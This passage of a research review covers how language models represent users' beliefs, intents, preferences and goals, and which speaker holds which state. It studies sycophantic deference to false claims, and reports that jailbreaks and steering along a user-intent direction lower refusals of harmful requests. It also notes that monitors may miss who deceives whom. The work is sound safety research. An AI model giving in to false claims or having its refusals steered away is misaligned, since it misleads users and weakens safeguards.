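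The opinion heads don't seem to carry the answer itself either. Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one question into an unrelated trivia question. When the output came from a head that retrieves answers, it made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Output from the opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. These heads seem mainly to carry a pointer to the option the user picked out, which has meaning only in its original prompt. This closely resembles the "first drink" that Prakash and colleagues found in a different task.

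Users can also apply pressure without stating an opinion, by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, this pushback engaged largely different heads than a stated opinion did, with only four of the top ten in common. Several of the heads specific to this pushback encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible because the user has given the model no alternative to adopt. No single representation of "what the user thinks" therefore produces both kinds of sycophantic agreement. Gemma changed its answer after this kind of pushback on fewer than 1% of questions, too few to study.

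### Does it matter who holds the opinion?

Chen and colleagues varied the wording of the opinion but not who held it. Their "opinion heads" might therefore respond specifically to the user's belief, or to any answer suggested in the prompt.

To find out whether chat training creates the heads, they compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after that training, replacing "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both models. Before chat training, the model has no users and the sentence has no stated author, so those heads can hardly depend on a concept of a chatbot's user. But chat training more than doubled the average effect of the ten heads that were strongest afterwards, while leaving the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged. The model may have learned to give more weight to what users say, or to whatever the prompt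 contains.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how the source of an opinion affects models' answers. They gave four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) factual questions that the models could answer correctly. Then they added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option and attributed it to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

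The false claim changed the models' answers whoever made it, but credible outside sources changed them far more often than the user did. The models followed an unnamed source more often when it was described as having been right 90% of the time than 50%, and more often at 50% than at 20%. A tool's result was especially influential, but for most models, a user's statement that the tool had returned the answer was nearly as influential. The apparent quality of the evidence therefore mattered more than whether it came from the tool or the user.

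Some of this movement is reasonable. Suppose a source is right with probability r and a question has ten options. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, then by Bayes' rule naming an option multiplies the odds of that option against any other by

r / ((1 − r)/9)

which is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. But the researchers had picked the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and people who are wrong probably favour it too. If half of all mistakes land on that option, the 20% source's endorsement multiplies its odds against the correct answer by about 0.2/0.4, or one half, and should make the model less inclined to choose it.

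In one comparison, a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed another. Models that changed their answer sided with the professor, the more credible source, more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This is evidence against the idea that the models changed their answers mainly to please the user.

To test whether models flatter the person who will read their reply, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models had understood the instructions, since they answered questions about them correctly and used them in a side task where the best choice depended on who received the reply.

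This is good evidence that the models don't adjust their flattery to suit their audience, but weaker evidence that they don't flatter out of habit. A model that training had rewarded for agreeing with users might keep doing so when the user isn't watching. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have discouraged flattery even when the user was watching.

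### Removing deference removes useful correction too

If models treat a user's opinion as one more piece of evidence, a model that resists users should also resist better sources. The four models in the study fit this pattern. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, while Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 was also rejecting valid corrections.

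Two behaviours can vary together without a common cause inside the network. Shapira and colleagues looked for one in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by finding the weights that support deference to users and setting them to zero. For a weight w and a sycophantic answer with loss ℓ (higher when the answer is less likely), the predicted effect of removing the weight is

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

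A large positive value means that the answer should become less likely without w. The researchers averaged this value over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user, excluded weights that seemed important for ordinary answers, and removed the top 1,000 out of billions. None of the examples contained a claim from an outside source.

The removal made both models less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. For example, Llama changed 49% of its answers when a user challenged them, down from 85%. Scores on most general tests changed little, but both models also became less responsive to sources described as reliable. The table shows, in log odds, how far each claim moved the model towards the answer that claim asserted.

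| Claim | Made by | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | User | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer | Reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Right answer | User | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer | Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the edit reduced reliable sources' influence by a slightly larger percentage than users' influence, although the researchers had chosen the weights using only users. In Qwen, it reduced users' influence somewhat more. For wrong answers, for example, users' influence fell by 42% and reliable sources' influence by 36%.

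The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. When the selection was based on plain factual recall, the overlap was 1% or less. But repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlaps of 39% and 30% are less than half of what identical mechanisms would give. Some of the sycophancy weights outside the overlap may be specific to users, or just to phrases like "I believe".

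The edit did not consistently reduce other behaviours that people call sycophancy. For example, feedback on users' arguments became less positive in Llama but more positive in Qwen. The findings about factual claims shouldn't be generalised to these other behaviours.

### A belief of the user's, or a claim in the transcript

These results suggest that a model may treat much of a "user's belief" as a claim in the text, weighting it by how well supported it looks. The model may make little use of the fact that the claim is attributed to the user.

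Studies of sycophantic agreement measure how far the user's opinion changes the model's own answer, which is different from whether the model tracks the user's belief. A model that tracks Noor's belief can answer both that she expects oat milk and that the pitcher contains almond milk. A model could also represent the user's belief accurately and still give it too much weight, or represent it and reject it. In the second case the answer wouldn't change, so the experiment wouldn't detect that the model had represented the belief.

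One could distinguish these two possibilities by switching off the opinion heads and asking Llama which option the user is likely to mark in tomorrow's exam. If the heads carry the user's belief, Llama should do badly on that question. If they only let a claim influence Llama's answer, it should still predict that the user will mark hydrogen, while answering helium itself. Changing who holds the belief would also help. The prompt "My sister believes the answer is (B), but I don't" contains the same claim but doesn't attribute it to the user.

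Some evidence suggests that models give users' opinions special weight. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, credible sources outweighed the user, but the user outweighed a neutral third party, such as a friend with no stated expertise. A friend's guess should be worth about as much as the user's, so the difference between their effects measures deference to users better than the total effect of the user's opinion. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) build this comparison into *BASIL*, a method for measuring sycophancy that asks a model for a probability with no outside opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's. The difference between the last two answers is the part of the effect that depends on the user. They note that mentioning only a third party's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so the comparison could understate the user's special influence.

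*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in seven models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. An expert's opinion changed the models' answers more when the expert was the user ("I believe") than when it was someone else ("they believe"), and the rate of agreement was 13.6% higher on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first-person wording also changed the activations in later layers more. But the same pattern appeared in models such as Pythia, which had no chat training and therefore no role for a user. Part of the effect must therefore come from the word "I" or from how people use it in ordinary text.

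Wang and colleagues also varied how much expertise the user claimed, for example by presenting the user as a novice new to the subject or an authority who set its standards. This changed how often models agreed with the user's mistakes by no more than 4.4% in any model. The result seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models follow sources more when those sources seem reliable. But the two studies used mostly different models, and models may give less weight to users' descriptions of themselves than to descriptions of other people. Shapira and colleagues also stated reliability more plainly, for instance as a percentage.

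Wang and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their explanation that the models don't represent the user's expertise at all. They compared the average activations in Llama's last layer for beginners, intermediates and experts, and found them very similar to one another and almost opposite to those for users who stated an opinion without any introduction. But the largest difference among these prompts is whether they contain an introduction, and this could easily hide smaller differences between levels of expertise. Activations in the last layer also mostly reflect the next word, which here was the letter of an answer. A probe trained to tell beginners from experts using activations from the middle layers would be a fairer test. If it succeeded, expertise would be another example of something a model represents about a user but doesn't use in its reply.

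## The user's intent and goals

A user's beliefs about a subject are a poor guide to what they want from a chatbot. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive chatbots' safety guardrails, pairs the question "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?" with two possible users. One is preparing for a camping trip and wants to learn survival skills. The other is planning a crime in a remote area and wants to burn the evidence.

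| | The camper | The criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Content: what the request asks for | Ways to light a fire without matches | The same |
| Harmfulness: whether such an answer is dangerous | Hardly | The same |
| Purpose: why the user wants it | To practise a survival skill | To burn evidence |
| Larger aim: what the purpose serves | To cope alone outdoors | To get away with a crime |

The two users differ only in their purpose and larger aim, and the model can represent those only if the conversation contains some evidence of them. *User intent* here means the purpose a model attributes to the user. Safety research often uses "harmful intent" more loosely, for any prompt that requests something harmful, but the instructions for judging prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) treat the literal content and the underlying purpose as separate questions.

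### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses a request may have represented it as harmful, or may only have learned to refuse certain wordings. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Llama and Qwen chatbots by examining activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At each token, they compared the activations for requests the model handled wrongly with those for harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it answered. When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other requests that the model answered.

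Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A general push towards refusal language would have favoured "No", so the harmfulness direction must do something other than that. The changing-room question would test a representation of gender in the same way.

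Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. In Qwen2, a classifier built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the harmful prompts that succeeded through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. *SafeDepth* (2026) likewise reports that a probe could identify harmful prompts from a model's middle layers, but running or skipping a later layer could reverse the refusal.

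These experiments concern the request. The added question is about what the prompt could cause, so its answer should be the same whether a camper or a criminal typed the fire question.

### One axis for intent, trust and hostility

In 2024 Asma Ghandeharioun and others reported in *Who's Asking?* that the kind of person a model perceives its user to be can affect whether it reveals harmful information. Holmov and colleagues studied the user's intent with the user vectors from Belief Self-Distillation, which compress a model's answers to questions about its user. They compared the directions for four attributes: whether the user is benign or adversarial, trusting or sceptical of AI, tolerant or intolerant of its errors, and conversational or hostile. The directions nearly coincided in all three of their models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

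A user vector's position along the intent direction also predicted refusals. On 390 prompts from a collection of forbidden questions, the AUC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored as more adversarial than a randomly chosen answered one 94% of the time. But the requests differed between prompts, so the score could reflect only how dangerous each request sounded, not a separate judgement about the user.

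Holmov and colleagues then kept the requests the same and changed only the vector. On a standard set of harmful requests, Llama refused 98% without any edit and 62% when they shifted the represented intent from adversarial to benign. Refusals fell to 87% when they edited the user's represented gender instead, and to an average of 87% with random edits of the same size. So almost any edit of that size would have caused about 11 of the 36 percentage points of the drop, and the other 25 or so depended on the edit's direction.

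The researchers conclude that the effect is specific to inferred intent, but gender is a fairly weak control. The closest alternative explanations are trust in AI and tolerance of errors, which they did not edit separately in this test. The directions for both almost match the one for intent, so editing them would probably lower refusals too.

It would be odd for a good concept of intent to overlap so much with scepticism. Plenty of people distrust chatbots and mean no harm, and a criminal may be perfectly polite. One explanation is that the model has a general sense of threat, or of a difficult user, and answers all four questions from it. The data could also have produced the overlap. Holmov and colleagues mixed jailbreaks with ordinary chats, and each direction is a difference between two averages. Suppose that a share p of the users whom the model considers sceptical come from the jailbreaks,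 and a share q of those whom it considers trusting. The direction between them is then

d = (p − q)(μ_J − μ_C) + r

where μ_J and μ_C are the average user vectors for jailbreaks and ordinary chats, and r collects the differences between sceptical and trusting users within each source. If p is much larger than q for scepticism, and the same is true of hostility and the other two attributes, all four directions will point largely along μ_J − μ_C, even in a model that distinguishes the attributes well. Recomputing the directions from ordinary chats alone would show how much of the overlap remains.

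The vector may also partly encode the model's decision to refuse. Holmov and colleagues read it at the last token of the conversation, and Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also write in a post about their work that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. A single axis that predicts refusals across many kinds of request resembles the uniform refusal signal more than a set of judgements about particular harms.

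For now, a general sense of threat explains the results about as well as a concept of intent. To distinguish between them, researchers could compare how the model represents a rude camper and a polite criminal who both ask the fire question. The model is tracking purpose if it places the criminal nearer the adversarial end, and manner if it places the camper there.

### Why someone shows a chatbot a birdhouse

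Studying purposes unrelated to safety avoids the overlap with refusal. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people show a chatbot something they have made. Some senders want it recognised as an achievement and others want it criticised. Both kinds of message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the preceding sentence, where the sender says either that they are proud of the object or that they would rather hear about its flaws now.

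Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each purpose, trained probes on seven pairs and tested them on the eighth. The probes read the model's activations just before the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small chatbot, their accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, while a classifier based on word counts scored 48%, about chance. Probes also reached 100% in five other models of up to 14 billion parameters. In two of the models, probes scored 99% on versions from before chat training.

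The word-count baseline was likely to do poorly on the held-out phrasing, which used words that were rare in its training data. A classifier built on word embeddings would be a fairer baseline. It would associate both "blunt" and "flaws" with criticism, so it might have done well without representing a sender.

In a harder version, the sender never states the purpose. The birdhouse is either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests the sender wants appreciation, or about to go into a portfolio, which suggests the sender wants scrutiny. The probes were right 87 to 95% of the time and the word counter 65%. Presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probes might have been detecting warmth. To test this, Kwon trained probes on warm messages with both purposes and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, not far above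 chance. For another pair of unstated purposes, wanting a difficulty heard or wanting it solved, the probes were right 71 to 86% of the time and the word counter 57%. These results come closer than any safety experiment to showing that models represent why the user is writing, though Kwon invented all the senders and their sentences.

The replies often didn't fit the sender's purpose. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B withheld unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Two other models did no better, while the remaining three withheld it 82 to 93% of the time. Stating what the sender wanted in Qwen's instructions raised its figure to 93%, but telling it to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Apparently the vaguer instruction prompted the model to offer more help.

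Steering towards "wants recognition" at a later layer raised Qwen's figure to 98%. But it also reduced the share of users who received criticism after explicitly asking for it, from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another, with a smaller drop in Llama, from 68% to 42%. Kwon interprets this as the edited purpose overriding the request, but a direction that simply suppressed feedback would have had the same effect. Kwon responds that the steering direction is almost perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is weak evidence, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space of this size, and two different directions can influence the same behaviour. Kwon also reports that steering worked no better than random pushes for senders who wanted a difficulty heard.

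A more informative test would have the steered model write the user's next message after someone has criticised the birdhouse. If the model represents the user as wanting recognition, the message should sound disappointed, whereas suppressing feedback would not obviously have that effect.

### Desires and intentions in a negotiation

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for beliefs, desires and intentions in dialogues, including negotiations where two people divide food, water and firewood for a trip. They first describe a failure much like the one Kwon found. When asked what the other person wants, a model correctly answers firewood, but when told only to continue the negotiation, it offers water.

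To find where a model represents such desires, the researchers gave the dialogue to one copy of the model and moved its activations from a single layer into a second copy that had not seen the dialogue. They then asked the second copy how much each person wanted each item. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy's best scores in the negotiations were 41% for desires, 28% for beliefs and 16% for intentions, all from the first few layers. By layer 24, every score was below 10%.

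Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode mental states early, but the second copy could have inferred the desires itself, through the text inversion that Bauer and colleagues warn about. The earliest layers contain little besides the words, yet activations from the first layer tested scored nearly as well as the best. The decline in scores at later layers is also ambiguous, because activations from deep in one copy may be in a form that the other can't decode.

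The reader might also score well by guessing. In another set of dialogues, where one person tries to persuade another, Qwen's second copy correctly identified the intention of the person being persuaded 91% of the time from the first layer and 76% from layer 27, where its scores for beliefs had dropped to about 26%. The intention scores could be high because one answer is very common, but the published results do not include the score for always choosing that answer. Li and colleagues, the separate group that tested decoders on invented biographies, found a similar problem with Patchscopes, which also uses an untrained reader. Patchscopes had seemed to extract a person's favourite sport from the activations, but a model given no activations did about as well with the same number of guesses.

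The CoSToM method then trains the early layers of the first copy until the second copy, which stays fixed, gives the labelled answers. Accuracy in reading one negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. Because the first copy is learning to write the answers in a form the second can read, the improvement shows what Llama can learn to represent but is little evidence of what it represented before. The training also helped with the conversation itself. In the negotiations, human judges rated the trained model's grasp of the other person's mental state at 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for ordinary Llama.

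### Preferences and missing details

A user's lasting preferences lie between the purpose of one request and a larger aim. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry them. They gave models a profile of a user's past text and a task such as writing a headline in that user's manner, then switched off one head at a time. A head's score is the average of

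(loss without the head) − (loss with the head)

where the loss is higher when the model finds the user's actual text less likely. A head that helps with headlines in general would also get a high score. Repeating the measurement with another user's profile would show which heads matter for this user in particular.

Amplifying the chosen heads' influence gave mixed results. Qwen2-7B's accuracy at choosing a user's tags for films reached 39%, compared with 24% for the best rival method, but every rival method did better on all three models at writing titles for a researcher's papers. "Preference" here mostly means resemblance to what the user has written or chosen before. Work on preferences that users express in conversation has mainly studied the models' replies. For example, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) finds that models follow preferences less well as conversations get longer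 and users express their preferences less directly.

Sometimes a request leaves out information the model needs to help the user at all. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an *ambiguous* request, which could pose more than one problem, from an *underspecified* one, which poses a clear problem but omits information needed to solve it. The fire question is underspecified because the best method depends on whether the user has a lens, a battery or only damp wood.

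Models carry a signal that a question is missing information. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell questions that lacked a detail, such as a time or place, from questions that had enough context. The probes were right 91 to 97% of the time in three chatbots, and sometimes a single neuron carried most of the signal. Steering such neurons moved the models from answering directly towards abstaining or asking for clarification. However, the probes still need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the question's text, because a program that only looked for dates and place names might sort many of these questions correctly. The signal also appeared in early layers, as a surface cue would.

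Even a genuine signal that a query is ambiguous wouldn't represent the different things the user might mean or how likely each is. It also doesn't reliably lead the model to ask a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous queries when asked to judge them but rarely request clarification.

### Goals with several steps

The most detailed evidence on structured goals comes from programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four tasks to program in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the next task. When they added this output to a separate run of the model, the model could describe the task correctly in that run about 90% of the time, three tokens before the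 code for it began. When they moved the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the task in C++ in about 87% of cases. The heads must therefore represent the task separately from the code that carries it out.

The representation lasts while the model writes the code, but the model doesn't seem to store it. Information can move to a later token only through attention, and each move takes a layer, so a state that forms late in the network can be passed on only a few times. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the user's list and comparing it with the code so far. To test this, they replaced what a wider set of 250 heads read from the list with what those heads would have read from a different list. The model switched to the other list's next task about 94% of the time. Replacing the heads' record of progress produced the predicted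 task 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads.

Llama retrieves what Carla believes is in the cup in much the same way. If chatbots also handle their users' wishes this way, researchers looking for a single lasting state that represents what the user wants might not find one, even in a model that follows those wishes well.

The tasks in these experiments are the model's own next steps, and the user has spelled them out. The experiments don't address why a user would want the palindromes. A model could likewise list every step of making a fire by friction without representing whether the user wants the fire for camping or for a crime.

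Some evidence suggests that networks can infer unstated goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to predict the movements of agents in a grid world. Probes could read the agents' current sub-goals from its activations, although the training data contained no sub-goal labels. But the network doesn't process language, and the agents pursue only a few simple goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests language models on a more relevant task, identifying a person's true goals from a plan, but it examines only the models' answers.

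Evidence that a chatbot represents its user's larger aims is therefore thin. None of these studies finds a representation of an unstated aim that shapes replies to several different requests. A study could look for one by ruling out what the user asked for while leaving her aim unchanged. Suppose the camper has mentioned over several messages that she wants to spend a winter alone in a cabin, asks about making fire, and then learns that the forest bans open flames. If the model represents her aim, it should suggest stoves and warm clothing instead, and the same activations should also affect its advice on what food to pack.

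## Who is speaking, and which person it is

If a model represented the camper's wish to spend a winter alone in a cabin, it would also have to attach that wish to her, and not to a brother she quotes as wanting to sell the place. An AI serving an overseer would likewise have to connect each wish with the person who holds it, and to tell the overseer from anyone else who types in the user's turn.

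### Attaching a trait to a person

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model that registered only Alice, Bob, Paris and Bangkok could not say who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call this the binding problem and propose that models solve it by adding a label, or *binding ID*, to each member of a pair:

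person's vector = f(person) + b(k)

country's vector = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g give the vectors for the person and the country, while b(k) and c(k) are labels that mark them as belonging to pair k. Alice and France are in the first pair, and Bob and Thailand are in the second. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country with the matching label.

To test this in LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model, the researchers estimated the difference between the two labels and used it to swap the labels on the countries without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the labels on the people instead had a similar effect. Swapping both sets of labels brought accuracy back to at least 97%, so the edits had not simply damaged the activations.

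These labels closely resemble the ordering IDs that link Carla to her cup. They may work less well in a long conversation that mentions many people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in nine models, lookup by position works well for things introduced near the beginning or end of a text but is unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on other mechanisms.

To learn what a model has attached to its user, a researcher needs a tool that shows which attribute the model has paired with which person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) designed probes for this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." the probes aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A version for chatbots could output Owns(user, Rolls-Royce), which would show directly what researchers had to infer in the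 car-brand test by comparing sentences.

Tools that list concepts can lose track of which person has which role. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic identified a small part of the residual stream that they could translate into words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that part records who does what to whom. They gave three open-weight models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, where either might treat the other. A probe on the full residual stream identified a person's role about 98% of the time. A probe on the part that translates into words was right 57 to 59% of the time, slightly worse than one on a random part of the same size. A monitor that read only this part might therefore respond in much the same way to "the user plans to deceive the model" and "the model plans to deceive the user".

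The 98% applies to pairs of people in the probe's training data. When the researchers trained it on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this reversal to the probing set-up. Whatever the cause, the two roles are clearly distinguishable in the full activations, but this probe did not learn a general code for "the one who acts" that worked on a new pair.

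### What the role labels add

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a chat's role markers by placing the same short text in three conversations, as an earlier message from the assistant, a message from the user, or a system message from the operator. (This group is different from the two Li-led groups in earlier sections.) In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the user's and operator's versions were closer to each other than to those for the assistant's version.

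Seven of the 13 models could also recognise their own messages. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the message was its own and at most 0.07 otherwise. The researchers found the eight directions in each layer that best separated the assistant's version of a message from the user's version. When they replaced the values along those directions in the model's own message with those from the user's version, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in all seven set-ups they tested. The reverse edit made the models answer "you" for some of the user's messages. The directions do more than supply the word "you", because the same edits also affected a guessing game in which a model had to work out from a message's author whether it or the user had picked the secret number.

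These 13 models most clearly mark the difference between themselves and everyone else. They don't mark the user as distinctly, though the test texts were neutral descriptions without the requests and the "I" that real users' messages usually contain. Part of the assistant's mark comes from formatting. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages, and removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning first.

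Li and colleagues kept the wording identical, so a model could use only the label and its formatting to identify the speaker. In ordinary conversations, the wording also varies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on its role label.

Role labels cannot separate two people who share the user's turn, such as a couple talking to one voice assistant. A model could distinguish them by voice, but *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) reports that leading speech models rely on what people are likely to say rather than on how they sound. The paper tests this by using voice cloning to change who speaks a line while keeping the transcript the same.

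A speaker's role also affects how much weight a model gives to a statement. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether 52 models relied more on information from the user or from their own earlier turns. Among the open-weight models, those tuned to follow instructions significantly favoured the user's information, while reasoning models favoured it only weakly. Training on human preferences strengthened this preference, and training on written-out reasoning weakened it. Because the preference is for the user role and not a particular person, a stranger who borrowed an overseer's laptop would benefit from it as much as the overseer.

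### Whose emotion is it?

The most detailed evidence on how a model assigns a state to one speaker or the other comes from research on emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion randomly assigned to each speaker. For each of 171 emotions, they computed two directions for the human's emotion and two for the assistant's, in each case one from the human's turns and one from the assistant's.

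The four directions formed two pairs. The human's sadness during the human's turns had almost the same direction as the assistant's sadness during the assistant's turns. The human's sadness during the assistant's turns likewise matched the assistant's sadness during the human's turns. Directions from different pairs were nearly perpendicular. Claude therefore seems to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. For a sad user and a calm assistant, the arrangement would be:

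| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's sadness | "Present speaker is sad" | "Other speaker is sad" |
| The assistant's calm | "Other speaker is calm" | "Present speaker is calm" |

These representations are not specific to a chatbot's user. The researchers found very similar directions when they renamed the two speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". This model therefore probably uses general representations of emotion, with the turn determining whose emotion they describe. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had left this question open.

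This arrangement could mislead anyone who trains a probe only on users' messages. A sadness probe trained that way would track the user's sadness while the user writes, then switch to the assistant's during the reply, when the user's sadness should shape the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues saw such a switch in eight prompts where a suitable reply would differ in emotional tone from the message. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the last token before the reply. The later readings correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content, at 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones.

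The "other speaker" directions also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react. A reading of "other speaker is sad" during a reply could therefore partly reflect the assistant preparing to give comfort.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else. On new cases, it chose the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, so the team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data.

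They did find that the model could recover an emotion when needed. In sentences saying that one person was calm and another was not, the right emotion became active again when the text referred back to either person. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for objects placed in boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes at the final token. Models also seem to look up a character's beliefs and a user's listed tasks only when they need them.

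### Writing as the user

Developers increasingly test AI agents on simulated users, played by another language model. These simulations tend to be too patient and helpful. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to the user's role and might correct this. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 720 real conversations and had it reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The role vector is the average difference

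v = mean(h_user − h_assistant)

where each h is the activation vector at the first token of a reflection. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, the topic should largely cancel out.

The researchers steered the model along v while it wrote requests to an assistant. In a request for help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote one long sentence about reviewing the manual and organising the parts. The steered model wrote "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and asked for guidance. Steering at layer 11 raised the average score for resemblance to real users from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed modestly away from most of 20 assistant-like traits, including cooperative and accommodating.

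However, the scale rates only brevity, informality and how gradually the writer gives information. A direction for short, casual writing would score well even if it didn't represent a user. A second test asked the model to predict when real people would abandon a conversation. Steering raised the share of conversations where it predicted an early exit from 48% to 67%, but didn't make it much better at judging when a person would leave. It named the exact turn only about 4 to 6% of the time at every steering strength.

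In simulated maths tutoring, steering made the writing style more like that of real students. But it also exaggerated the behaviour the simulator was instructed to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. It could also override individual students' profiles, so that a student who was supposed to ask long, careful questions might become another terse, impatient user. Steering a model towards the user's role can therefore interfere with its representation of a particular user. The vector comes from a model speaking as a user, and the model may represent the person it is answering differently.

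A model retains part of the assistant's role even when it plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that four role-play personas all kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whether a model anticipates how a user will react to its answer. They had 11 open-weight models answer a question and then continue from the start of a new user turn. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they rarely wrote a message that responded to the answer. Many repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 42% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-ups stayed near zero. When the 27-billion-parameter model could also choose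 less likely tokens, its follow-up rate rose to 22%.

A low rate of follow-ups is weak evidence that a model has no expectations about its user, because someone who has just received a complete answer to a maths problem has little reason to write back. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the answer, genuine follow-ups by one model, GLM-4.7, rose from 1% to 55%. One was "Complete your answer." The chatbots trained to hide their user's gender also revealed it when they wrote the user's next message. Models can evidently use information about the user when writing as the user, even if they don't always do so.

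### When the model recognises its user

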